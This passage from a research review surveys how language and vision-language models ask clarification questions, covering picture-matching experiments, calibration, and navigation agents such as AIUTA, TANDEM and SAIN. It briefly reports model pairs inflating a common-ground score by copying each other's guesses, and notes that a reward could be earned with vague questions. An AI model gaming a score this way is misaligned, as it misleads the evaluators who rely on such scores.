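If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 100%, the gain is 1 bit. The model also gets a separate bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions about financial tables. It asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. A version trained only by imitation never asked, although imitation had taught the same base model to ask almost perfectly in the shopping game. One likely reason is that the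 financial questions came without a list of candidates that showed when to ask.

This kind of reward depends on how the answerer behaves. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar measure to train a model that helps other programs with customer-service tasks. They made their simulated user reveal information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the simulated user had revealed information more freely, the model could have earned high rewards for vague questions.

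Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found the same problem of stopping too early in simulated medical cases where each question carried a penalty and the best strategy was known. Training with GRPO and a reward only for the final outcome often raised the average score even though the model asked too few questions, sometimes only one. In their diagnosis task, extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty improved the results in all three training runs. In another task, too much credit led the model to ask too many questions, which fits the earlier point that a question can reduce uncertainty without improving the final choice. The evidence on dangerous cases is limited because the diagnosis test had only two high-risk patients.

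### How far the results carry

Deciding whether to ask was much easier in the shopping game than in a real shop. An unambiguous request came with a list of one object, so a model could decide by checking whether the list had more than one entry. Perfect scores on this decision are therefore little evidence that a model can notice ambiguity. Deciding when to stop asking is a harder test, but only 232 of the 2,483 games needed more than one question.

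A real system would also have to find the candidates itself. The best system in the SIMMC 2.1 competition scored 70.5 out of 100 on this task, using a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included objects. If the system's list of candidates left out the right jacket, asking more questions would not help, as with the cup hidden behind the kettle.

The questions are unlike those a shop assistant would ask. The game withholds colour, pattern and type of garment, so when a customer says "the grey one", the model may have to ask about the brand. About 70% of the imitation-trained model's questions concerned brand, price, rating or size. In the original SIMMC dialogues, the assistant knows these facts and the customer knows only what the objects look like. The scripted customer can report which sizes of a garment are available across the shop, but a real customer would probably say "I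 don't know".

Some of the ambiguity may also be artificial. Just before the customer asked "How highly rated is that one?", the assistant had recommended a yellow and white tank top, and most people would assume the customer meant this top. In 51% of the ambiguous test games, no later turn in the dialogue named a single object, so the researchers had to choose the referent themselves, sometimes at random. The "right" object was therefore not always the one the original customer had in mind, but the game is still fair because the scripted customer answers consistently about the chosen object.

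## Controlled comparisons of dialogue and single-pass prediction

Khebour and Krishnaswamy knew how many questions each shopping request needed, but their model received no images of the shop. Other researchers give a VLM the images and compare its choices with and without a conversation. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison, varying how much information about the target a model received at the start and how much it had to get by asking. A different paper with almost the same title introduced GuessBench in 2025.

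### Four starting points

The task resembles the card-matching experiment of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. The answerer sees a series of target pictures. The questioner sees the same pictures in a different order, usually mixed with a few others, and has to pick out each target in turn. There were four conditions:

- Full description, no questions: the model reads a person's description of the target and chooses. This is single-pass prediction.
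- Full description, optional questions: the model reads the same description but may ask about it before choosing.
- One weak attribute: the model starts with the least helpful detail from the description and has to ask for the rest.
- No description: the model has only its own questions, and the answerer may reply only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

Wang and Rambow used four sets of pictures (one of dogs, two of baskets, and one of tangram figures), with 12 to 18 candidates in each. The 536 descriptions came from 48 recorded conversations in which people had matched the same pictures with high accuracy. To find the weak attribute, GPT-5.4 split each description into single features and picked the one least useful for identifying the target. For example, it might reduce "no handles, brownish, thicker at the tip" to "brownish".

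GPT-5.4 also served as the answerer. It received the target pictures and the full human description, and in the weak-attribute condition it was instructed to reveal information gradually. The questioner had to choose after ten turns. Ten turns are enough in principle, even if the answers count as turns, because five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate 32 candidates.

### What the questions added

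The table gives the percentage of targets each of the eight models found. The newest, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released successors.

| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, optional questions | One weak attribute | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
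| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Optional questions raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, but by only 1 to 4 points. Only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant. That is weak evidence by itself, because eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time even if questions had no effect. Still, gains in seven of the eight models suggest a small real effect. A large effect was unlikely because models asked few questions when they already had a full description. On the tangrams, GPT-5.4 asked 0.6 questions per target and GPT-5.4-Mini asked 0.2.

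When the models started with one weak attribute and could ask questions, four did better than they had with a full description and no questions, and four did worse. None of the gains was significant, but GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had significant losses of more than 10 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro evidently obtained nearly all the information it needed by asking questions.

When given no description, all eight models scored below their single-pass accuracy, even though they asked the most questions in this condition. The drop was significant for every model except GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, which asked the fewest questions throughout, found only 13.5% of the targets.

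Single-pass prediction in this experiment started from a good description, so the comparison doesn't show that asking made the models worse. A robot that hears "bring me the cup" has only a poor description and must either guess or ask. With no description, a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. All eight models beat that by asking, and GPT-5.5 reached 59.7%. Wang and Rambow did not test how well the models choose when given only a weak attribute, such as "brownish", and not allowed to ask, so their results don't show how much the models gained by asking about an ambiguous description.

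The condition without a description removes the opening detail that the weak-attribute condition provides, but it also restricts answers to yes, no or unclear, which may explain much of the drop. When Llama 3.3 70B had to identify a hidden everyday object in *GuessingGame* (2025), open-ended questions had a clear advantage over yes-or-no questions. The answer to "What material is the object made of?" is useful whatever the object is, while a "no" to "Is it metal?" leaves most materials possible. Even when the model could ask anything, only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended.

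The tangrams were an exception to the averages. GPT-5.5 was 58 points behind people when it read their descriptions without asking questions, but only 41 points behind when it had no description and asked questions instead. This may be because it could ask about shapes rather than interpret comparisons such as "the ice skater". All the models also tended to do better when GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions, so the way people describe things is part of the difficulty.

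People matched the pictures in free conversation, which was not one of the four conditions, and scored well above nearly every model. Even in its best condition, Gemini-3.1-Pro was 6.8 points behind them overall, and GPT-5.5 was 25.3 points behind. Only Gemini-3.1-Pro equaled people on any set, finding all 100 targets in the first basket set after starting from one weak attribute. On the same set, it found 91 targets from the full descriptions alone and 97 when it could also ask about them. The paper's text reports the perfect score for the second basket set, but its tables show the model 8.3 points behind people there.

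Wang and Rambow also replaced the answerer with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two of the picture sets. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points with a full description and by 3.5 points with one weak attribute, as expected if a poor answerer does more harm to a questioner that depends on its answers. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Both answerers were programs, so this doesn't show how the models would do with a person answering.

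A further test used photographs of faces, with twelve expressions of the same person in each set. On average, five models found 48.7% of the faces with a full description, 47.8% with optional questions, 41.9% with one weak attribute and 30.7% with no description. GPT-5.4 did almost as well with its own yes-or-no questions (52.3%) as with the full description (53.7%). Another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions and answered the questions, which may have made the descriptions and answers easier for it to understand.

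### Confidence and second thoughts

A questioner has to judge when it has heard enough. With every choice, the models therefore reported their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Wang and Rambow sorted the choices into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct choices. If a model makes ten choices at 90% confidence and gets six right, it is overconfident by 30 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over the bands:

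ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of choices in band b and N is the total number of choices. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

The models reported lower confidence when they had to rely more on conversation, but they were still overconfident in most bands, especially with one weak attribute or no description. An overconfident questioner stops asking too soon, as in the earlier example of the two red cups. When three models played four rounds with the same pictures, their calibration did not consistently improve, even where their accuracy did.

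Like GPT-4o, some newer models commit to one object even after listing several. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. By default, Gemini-3.1-Pro committed to one object on 97% of the ambiguous items and GPT-5.4-Mini on 98.5%. When told to list the candidates first, they still committed to one on 10% and 54.7% of items, respectively. Wang and Rambow told the models in their experiment to ask for clarification if they needed it, so the many questions those models asked don't show that they would ask unprompted.

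Questioning can reduce overconfidence when the doubt is about what a picture contains. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models that could not see a picture question a VLM that could. These are not clarification questions, because they don't try to establish what someone meant. On everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone was 20.3% accurate, with an ECE of 0.49. When Qwen3.5-122B questioned it and was told to keep track of its beliefs, accuracy rose to 50.8% and the ECE fell to 0.22. These figures overstate the benefit of questioning, because the researchers kept only items on which the VLM was unreliable and the questioner was a much larger model. The researchers also measured confidence by how often repeated runs agreed, whereas Wang and Rambow's models stated their confidence.

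Whenever models could ask questions, Wang and Rambow also let them change earlier choices as they learned more. The models did so only 49 times, always after starting with a full or partial description. Of these changes, 26 corrected an error, 5 replaced a right choice with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong choice with another. Gemini-3.1-Pro corrected an error in 13 of its 17 changes. GPT-5.4 corrected none in its six changes, yet its confidence rose by 11.2 points on average. Revision produced a net gain of 21 correct choices out of more than 8,500, so it explains almost none of the benefit of asking questions.

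### More reasoning before each reply

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini can write more or less reasoning before they reply, and by default GPT-5.4 writes none. Wang and Rambow varied the amount of reasoning on the tangrams. The table shows the percentage of targets found and, in the last row for each model, the average number of questions.

| Model and condition | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
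| GPT-5.4, full description, no questions | 50.6 | 52.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4, full description, optional questions | 52.4 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4, questions per target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, full description, no questions | 24.4 | 26.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, full description, optional questions | 17.3 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, questions per target | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Reasoning improved both models' performance when they could ask questions, but had little effect or hurt performance when they could not. Nearly all the benefit came from raising reasoning effort to medium. Wang and Rambow interpret these results as a sign that reasoning helps models gather and combine evidence through conversation.

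That explanation fits GPT-5.4, which asked more questions as its effort rose, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.4-Mini. At high effort, the smaller model asked fewer than one question for every twenty targets, yet it found twice as many targets when questions were allowed, a difference of 15 points. So few answers cannot account for that difference. The two conditions also differ in their instructions and reply format, since only a model that may ask questions also writes a message to the answerer. Some of the smaller differences between conditions in the main experiment could have similar causes.

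Reasoning also complicates the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, which may partly explain why it did so much better than GPT-5.4 without a description.

### More facts or better questions

A robot that asks two questions about which of four cups a person wants may do better than one that guesses, but any two facts about the cup might have helped as much. Researchers can test whether the choice of questions mattered by having the same robot ask random questions and receive the same number of answers. They can test whether the conversation mattered by telling the robot at the start what the answers would have revealed, such as that the person wants the red cup on the counter. If the robot does equally well, the conversation helped only by supplying those facts.

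Wang and Rambow did neither, and they acknowledge that their conditions do not separate choosing questions from using answers, using memory, or matching words to pictures. Gemini-3.1-Pro was much better than GPT-5.5 at matching a full description to a picture. Without a description, however, it asked more questions and found slightly fewer targets, so GPT-5.5 probably asked better questions or used the answers better.

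Another approach is to score the questions and the final choice separately. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) does this for VLMs that select a physical measurement before answering a question:

P(evidence settles the answer and the answer is right) = P(evidence settles the answer) × P(answer is right, given that the evidence settles it)

If a robot's questions narrow the options to one cup in 80% of trials, and the robot then picks that cup 90% of the time, it succeeds for the right reason in 72% of trials. The robot needs to ask better questions if the first percentage is low, and to make better use of the answers if the second is low.

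A high task score does not necessarily mean that the dialogue was useful. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss photographs to work out which ones they could both see. Pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to people's 16.6, but they often inflated their score by copying each other's guesses in games where both players had the same correct answers.

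#### Random questions

Lee and colleagues included this control when they tested their GuessWhat?! program, which found far more objects when it asked the most informative questions than when it asked random ones. However, the program combined an object detector with small networks and was not a modern VLM.

Grand and colleagues came closest to this control with large language models. In their Battleship study, a model wrote several questions on each turn, and they calculated the expected information gain of each and asked the one with the highest. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question over the same model's unaided choice and virtually eliminated questions that could reveal nothing. When they applied their methods to the game Guess Who?, accuracy rose by 28.3 points for GPT-4o and 42.4 points for Llama 4 Scout. Those methods also help a model choose its moves and decide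 when to ask, so better questions may not explain the whole improvement.

Estimated information gain is a poor guide to choosing questions when the estimates are inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that uses such estimates to plan its questions, on questions about charts. With Qwen3.5-122B questioning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method scored 35.4%, while the instruction to keep track of beliefs scored 60.6%. They adapted the method only by changing its prompt, so it may not have allowed enough for the VLM's frequent mistakes.

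#### The same facts at once

Several studies have compared giving a model facts all at once with giving it the same facts over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on text tasks fell by 39% on average when a model received an instruction in pieces over several turns. When it received the same pieces in one message, it kept 95.1% of its original performance, so the loss came from splitting the instruction across turns, not from missing information. *Found in Conversation* (2026) presents a way to train models to close this gap by learning from their own behaviour on the complete instruction.

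The loss in accuracy seems smaller and less consistent for VLMs. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) split questions about pictures into three to six pieces and revealed one per turn, with the whole picture in view. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 55.9% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but from 40.8% to 14.2% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Repeating the complete question at the end raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy to 71.1%, well above the 55.9% it scored when it saw the question only once. A robot could similarly combine the answers it has received into one description, such as "the red cup on the counter", before it chooses an object.

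Splitting a task into turns can even improve performance. In *ReferFlow* (2026), models had to locate a sequence of objects in a picture. They did better when they received one step at a time than when they received the whole sequence at once, because they didn't have to keep track of their place in it.

#### Hearing the conversation without taking part

There is good evidence that people understand references better when they take part in a conversation than when they only overhear it. Schober and Clark (1989) had some people match cards in conversation with a director while others heard every word but could not ask anything. Those who took part matched the cards almost perfectly, while the listeners got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. This difference reflects control over the pace as well as the choice of questions, because participants could ask about whatever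 confused them and keep the conversation from moving on too soon.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave models the listener's role, using transcripts of conversations about the dogs and the first set of baskets. The people in those conversations had matched every card. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got between 46% and 77% right, although they could read the whole conversation before choosing. The models could not ask questions, so the study does not measure how much asking would have helped. A direct test would let one copy of a model ask questions, give another copy the transcript, and compare the two copies' choices.

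### Whether models use the answers

A clarification question helps only if the model can use the reply. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this in *'What are you referring to?'*, using the recorded dialogues in SIMMC 2.0. They compared how well four models identified the objects a customer meant, first just before the assistant asked for clarification and again just after the customer replied. The assistant's questions were already in the recordings, so the models did not choose when or what to ask. They scored the models with object F1, which works like the score in the SIMMC 2.1 competition.

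Three of the four models improved after the reply, by 4.4%, 5.4% and 11.1% relative to their earlier scores. The fourth, a simple language model used as the baseline, got 20.1% worse. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues suspect that it relied on patterns in the wording and on objects mentioned earlier, and that this approach failed when it had to combine the reply with the previous turn.

The model that gained most raised its score from 66.9 to 74.3. Its developers had also trained it to predict the properties of each object, which probably helped it use replies such as "the red jacket". Replies about position or neighbouring objects were the hardest for the models overall, but this model still improved from 66.5 to 72.6 on them. All four models are small by current standards. The improvement also doesn't show that a model combined the customer's reply with the original request, because the reply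 may be easier to interpret than the request.

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of dialogue while keeping the final request the same. It uses 480 Japanese instructions to a household robot, each paired with a photograph and an earlier conversation. Qwen3-VL-8B located the right object 63.5% of the time without the conversation and 79.0% with it. On ambiguous instructions, replacing the conversation with an irrelevant one eliminated the improvement, while shuffling the turns of the original conversation reduced accuracy only slightly. The model was therefore using what the speakers had said, not just responding to a longer prompt.

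However, some of the benefit was unrelated to resolving the reference. The researchers wrote 118 of the conversations so that they would not resolve any ambiguity, yet accuracy on those items still rose from 62% to 74%. The researchers suggest that these conversations contained other useful details about objects and positions.

The improvement also depended heavily on the kind of ambiguity. When the speaker left out the object, as Japanese allows in a request like "pass", the conversation raised accuracy from 24.2% to 84.5%. The gain was smallest, from 55.2% to 62.1%, for requests such as "pass me the mug" with more than one mug in view, the case most like the four cups. The same model was also least likely to recognise this kind of ambiguity. In a separate test without the conversations, it identified only 32.8% of these requests as ambiguous, compared with all of those that left out the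 object.

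## Simulated navigation: finding the right object in a building

A robot that hears "find the chair" in an unfamiliar house starts with no candidates in view, whereas the questioner in the picture-matching and shopping tasks could see them all. The robot has to explore, recognise each chair that comes into view, and decide whether to stop, ask or keep looking. It can fail because it doesn't know which chair the person wants or because it never gets to that chair. Questions can help with both problems, so a higher success rate does not show which one they solved.

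### Asking which one and asking the way

"Which chair do you mean?" is a clarification question, while "Which way should I go?" is a request for help with the search. A robot with a map showing every chair in the building would still have to ask which one the person wants, but it could then work out the way by itself.

An answer such as "It's in the study" directs the robot to a room and, if that room has only one chair, also identifies the chair. A robot that follows enough directions will reach the right chair even if it never learns what distinguishes that chair from the others.

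The first agents in this line of research mostly dealt with finding the route. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2020) collected over 2,000 conversations between pairs of people in simulated homes. One person searched for an object and asked questions, while the other could see a route planner's best next steps. An agent trained on this dataset, CVDN, has to work out where to go from such a conversation but asks no questions itself. In *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019), which introduced the HANNA task, an agent could request guidance only at set places in the building. In *Just Ask* (Chi and colleagues, 2020), an agent asked for and received help when it was unsure of its next move.

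### How AIUTA questions itself before it asks

Later researchers made identifying the right object the main difficulty. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoIN-Bench, a set of 1,649 searches in scanned homes. The user names only the kind of object, as in "Find the picture", and the home contains on average about five other objects of that kind. The agent has 500 moves and succeeds if it stops within 25 cm of a spot with a good view of the target. A VLM that sees an image of the target simulates the user. It can describe the object and its surroundings, but it cannot give directions.

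The researchers' own agent, AIUTA, adds questions to VLFM, an existing exploration program. It needs no training for the task. When VLFM detects an object of the right kind, AIUTA works through these steps:

1. A VLM, LLaVA 1.6, describes the object. A language model, GPT-4o, then asks LLaVA about details missing from the description, such as what a picture shows.
2. GPT-4o writes questions that check each detail, and LLaVA must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". AIUTA measures how unsure LLaVA is from the probabilities it gives the three answers.
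3. GPT-4o removes the doubtful details and scores how well the rest fits what the user has said so far.
4. If the score is 7 or more, the agent stops at the object. If it is below 5, the agent moves on without bothering the user. Otherwise, it asks the user a question and adds the reply to its list of facts.

The second step measures doubt as u, the entropy of the probabilities LLaVA gives the three answers, divided by its maximum of 1.58 bits. AIUTA accepts a detail if u is at most 0.75. If LLaVA gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the other answers 10% each, u is 0.58 and AIUTA keeps the detail. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, u is 0.82 and AIUTA rejects it. Without this check, the agent might ask the user about a nonexistent blue wall that LLaVA had described.

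AIUTA found 7.4% of targets of familiar kinds, 14.4% when the user called them by a synonym, and 6.7% of targets of new kinds. It asked fewer than two questions per successful search. VLFM by itself found at most 0.4%, but this comparison exaggerates the value of asking. With five distractors, a program that stops at the first object of the right kind should pick the target about one time in six, so a score near zero suggests VLFM also failed for other reasons.

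A test on a separate set of searches shows the effect of self-questioning more clearly. AIUTA found 14.5% of targets with 1.7 questions to the user. When Taioli and colleagues removed both self-questioning and the option to move on without asking, it found 9.2% with 3.6 questions. Removing only self-questioning reduced success to 8.6%. The user's answers therefore helped little unless the agent had a reliable description of what it saw.

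### An answerer that knows the whole house

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-LN Bench*, built a test in which the agent can also ask for directions. It again starts with only a kind of object, as in "Search for the chair", and can ask three kinds of question:

- **Attribute:** "What color is it?" GPT-4o answers from a record of the target's properties.
- **Route:** "Where should I go?" A program finds the shortest path to the target and describes the first four metres, using nearby objects as landmarks.
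- **Confirmation:** "Is this the right computer?" The program says yes if the target is in the centre of the agent's view and within three metres.

The researchers generated 41,891 practice searches, in which simple rules decided when to ask, and trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of them. In 500 test searches, this model found 15.4% of targets when it could not ask, 15.8% with one question, 18.6% with up to two and 20.2% with up to five. When allowed only one question, it usually asked about an attribute, and the answer hardly helped. Most of the improvement came with the second question, when the model could also ask for directions or confirmation.

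The same model found 21.8% of the targets when it started with a full description and received no replies, slightly more than when it started with "Search for the chair" and received replies. With both the full description and replies, it found 25.0%.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the failures of this model and of one trained without dialogue. When both started with only the kind of object, the model that could ask stopped at the wrong object of that kind 145 times, compared with 159 for the other model, and failed to get near the target 71 times, compared with 89. When both started with a full description, it stopped at the wrong object 124 times, compared with 143, and failed to get near the target 46 times, compared with 84. The largest difference was in failures to get near an object that the agent could already have identified from its description, as one would expect if the answers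 helped with the route.

People did far better than the model in the same houses. In 100 of the searches, human navigators with human partners found 93% of the targets and asked roughly two questions each. The trained model found 16% with human partners and 17% with the program. Even people sometimes confused two objects. In one search for "the stairs", the navigator and the partner meant different staircases in the same view, and the navigator stopped at the wrong one.

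Poor use of the camera explains much of the gap. *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 373 failed searches by an earlier system and found that the target had appeared in the camera images in 68% of them. The system looked at only a few images from its route and often missed targets that were visible only briefly. When the researchers gave their own model, based on Qwen3-VL-4B, all the images since its last decision, its success rate rose from 20.8% to 36.8%, while questions per search rose only from 2.4 to 2.8. Requiring it to mark and number each candidate raised the success rate to 42.0%, with three questions per search.

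When this model kept the record of a question for only 50 decisions, it asked again about objects it had already ruled out, which raised the number of questions per search to 3.3, compared with 2.7 when it kept the record for 400. Its success rate was still slightly higher with the shorter memory (43.4%, compared with 41.0%), possibly because old records contained mistakes.

### Scoring questions without the search

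A search can fail for many reasons, so its success rate is a poor measure of the agent's questions. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces QAsk-Nav, which tests questions and movement separately.

In the question test, the questioner reads a description and sees pictures one at a time, first several lookalikes and then the target. For each picture, it can ask a question or decide whether this is the object. The first wrong decision ends the game. The answerer is a VLM that sees a picture of the target. An image-editing model made the lookalikes by changing one to five details of a picture, such as the colour of a sofa or the plant beside it. The descriptions have six levels of detail, from "bed" to "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand".

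| Questioner | Correct decisions | Games with every decision correct | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.74 |
| AIUTA's question module | 30.3% | 19.9% | 1.15 |
| Light-CoNav | 45.1% | 33.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32.1% | 27.6% | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.3% | 89.4% | 0.96 |

The second column of percentages is the better measure. Most pictures show lookalikes, so a questioner that rejected every picture would make about 80% of its decisions correctly but never complete a game.

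Light-CoNav is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained on examples of reasoning and questions. It takes about one second per game, while AIUTA takes almost three minutes. Its average score does not reflect a serious weakness when the description gives only the kind of object, which is when questions matter most. In that case, Light-CoNav made 6% of its decisions correctly, compared with 42% for AIUTA. With the most detailed descriptions, Light-CoNav reached 68% and AIUTA fell to 20%.

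Light-CoNav had therefore learned to compare a picture with a description, but not to detect when the description was incomplete. This may be because it was trained to judge whether a picture matches a description, and any bed matches "bed". Recognizing the need for a question also requires taking into account that the house may contain other beds. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B had the same weakness and scored 2% on bare categories. Gemini-3-flash did best at every level, and its average of 93.3% leaves little room for a similarly low score, but Zorzi and colleagues consider it too large to run on a robot.

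Light-CoNav scored better with detailed descriptions, but this made little difference in full searches. When both agents explored with VLFM and started with the most detailed kind of description, Light-CoNav found 12.2%, 14.2% and 9.6% of targets on the three parts of CoIN-Bench, compared with 10.5%, 14.9% and 7.8% for AIUTA. More detailed descriptions helped at least as much as the new model did, since Light-CoNav found 9.1%, 11.6% and 6.4% of targets with less detailed ones.

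### Putting a price on each kind of help

If every question costs the same, an agent can do well by asking for directions again and again. The prices that Zhao and colleagues set for each type of question discourage this. To calculate them, the researchers had a small language model label 18,385 human-written directions, dialogues and object descriptions. For each kind of cue, such as a colour, a room name or a turn, they calculated a usefulness score:

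U = λ₁ × average importance + λ₂ × share marked as highly informative + λ₃ × share of texts where it ranked first

The λ values are fixed weights. To set them, the researchers averaged the scores of the cues for each type of question and rescaled the averages into penalties.

| Type of question | Example | Price | What the answer helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "What does it look like?" | 0.182 | Identity |
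| Region | "Which room is it in?" | 0.162 | Identity and search |
| Route | "Which way should I go from here?" | 0.240 | Search |
| Confirmation | "Is this the one?" | 0.103 | Identity |

The weighted success of a search is

1{d ≤ τ} × exp(−Σ w)

The first term is 1 if the agent's final distance d from the target is within the limit τ, and 0 otherwise. The sum adds the penalties w for the questions the agent asked. A failed search scores 0, and a successful search without questions scores 1. A successful search with one region question and one confirmation scores exp(−0.265), or 0.77. Adding a route question lowers this to 0.60.

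These penalties for asking reflect the amount of information received, not the user's time. They also depend on the texts used to set them, most of which describe routes. Someone who finds it tedious to explain which chair they mean might set very different penalties.

Before each decision, the researchers' own agent, TANDEM, receives the penalties for asking and the number of questions it has left. Using Qwen3.5-8B, it came within 1.5 metres of the target in 35.3% of 500 searches and asked 3.6 questions per search. Without questions, it succeeded in 20.0%. TANDEM's instructions prompted some of its questions by encouraging it to ask about appearance or region within its first two steps and about both within five.

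The 15-point gain cannot be mainly due to learning which object the user meant. According to Zhao and colleagues, the version without questions received a full description of the target at the start. The version with questions asked about appearance only 0.2 times per search, compared with 1.0 for the region, 1.3 for the route and 1.1 for confirmation. From the answers, it mostly learned where to go or whether it had arrived.

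The benefit looks much smaller in the weighted scores. Under the stricter distance limit, TANDEM's weighted success was 21.4%. The version without questions should score 20.0%, because the formula leaves plain success unchanged for an agent that asks nothing. The paper lists 14.2% for it, which the formula cannot produce. Under the three-metre limit, TANDEM's weighted success was 40.8%, while the version without questions had a plain success rate of 49.2%. With the penalty for questions, asking them raised the score slightly under the stricter limit and lowered it under the looser one.

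Zhao and colleagues also let four earlier agents ask the same types of question, first freely and then under TANDEM's restrictions. The success rates of three agents changed by less than one percentage point. GTA, for example, succeeded in 26.7% of searches when it asked freely, with 8.3 questions per search, and in 26.0% under the restrictions, with 3.4. The fourth agent, based on AIUTA, fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. It asked 3.6 route questions per search when it could ask freely and none under the restrictions. It also asked more questions of every other type when it could ask freely, so route help may not explain the whole difference.

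TANDEM asked more confirmation questions when the object was harder to identify. It averaged 0.05 per search in the easy group and 2.6 in the hard group, which had more distractors, while route questions rose only from 1.1 to 1.6. Removing only the route questions could show how much the confirmation questions helped, but the reported comparisons remove all questions at once.

### Success without directions

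Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIN*, provide the best evidence on this point, because they tested one agent with different kinds of question. SAIN uses VL-LN Bench's searches and answerer, and needs no training for the task. It stores every answer for later use:

- It compares each candidate with the facts in the user's description.
- It matches directions to a path on its map, and multiplies the value of exploring places along that path by up to four.
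- It labels a candidate as confirmed or rejected after a yes-or-no answer, and then approaches or avoids it.

| Questions allowed | Average questions | Target found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.6% |
| One description | 1.00 | 20.6% |
| One description, three confirmations | 1.84 | 17.4% |
| One description, three routes | 2.67 | 22.6% |
| One of each | 2.14 | 22.0% |
| One description, unlimited others | 4.58 | 25.4% |

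With 500 searches, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance, but the nine-point gain from a single description is too large for that. The description mostly helped the agent recognise the target and stop there. It did not help the agent reach more targets, since the agent came within three metres of the target in only 44% of searches with a description, compared with 56% without questions. The average search fell from 468 steps to 248.

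Two details weaken this result. The description can include the room, as in SAIN's example of a white-grey washing machine "in the storage room", so it may shorten the search as well as identify the object. The agent that asked no questions also seems to have rarely stopped at a candidate, perhaps because it had no facts to compare one with. An agent that stopped at a likely candidate would be a stronger baseline, and VL-LN Bench's trained model found 15.4% of targets without questions.

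That model gained only 0.4 points from its one question, while SAIN gained nine, probably because the answers SAIN received revealed more. The model had learned to ask about one randomly chosen attribute, such as colour or texture, whereas SAIN asked what the object looked like and received several facts at once. If a house has six wooden chairs, for example, learning that the right one is wooden doesn't distinguish it from the other five.

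When SAIN could not ask for directions, its success was 3.2 points lower with confirmations than without them. The difference may be due to chance. It could also come from the answerer's rule, under which "yes" means only that the target is nearby and in view. If two chairs are in view, SAIN may mark the wrong one as confirmed. Cao, Liu and colleagues suggest instead that confirmation helps only after the agent has found plausible candidates.

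Nearly all of SAIN's further improvement depended on route help. When it could ask every kind of question but could not favour places along the suggested path, its success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.0%, slightly below the result with one description. This restriction would not have hurt an agent that only needed to know which object the person meant.

GG-Nav shows that an agent can do well without directions. Zhu and colleagues trained it to ask only when it saw a new candidate, and the replies in its training depended only on which object was the target. It found 42.0% of targets on VL-LN Bench, far more than SAIN did with unlimited route questions. Asking about each new candidate suits a building, where the agent meets candidates one by one and cannot use a question to split them into equal groups, as it could with four cups on a counter. It is uncertain how much the questions contributed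 to GG-Nav's result, because all the versions in the main comparison could ask them.

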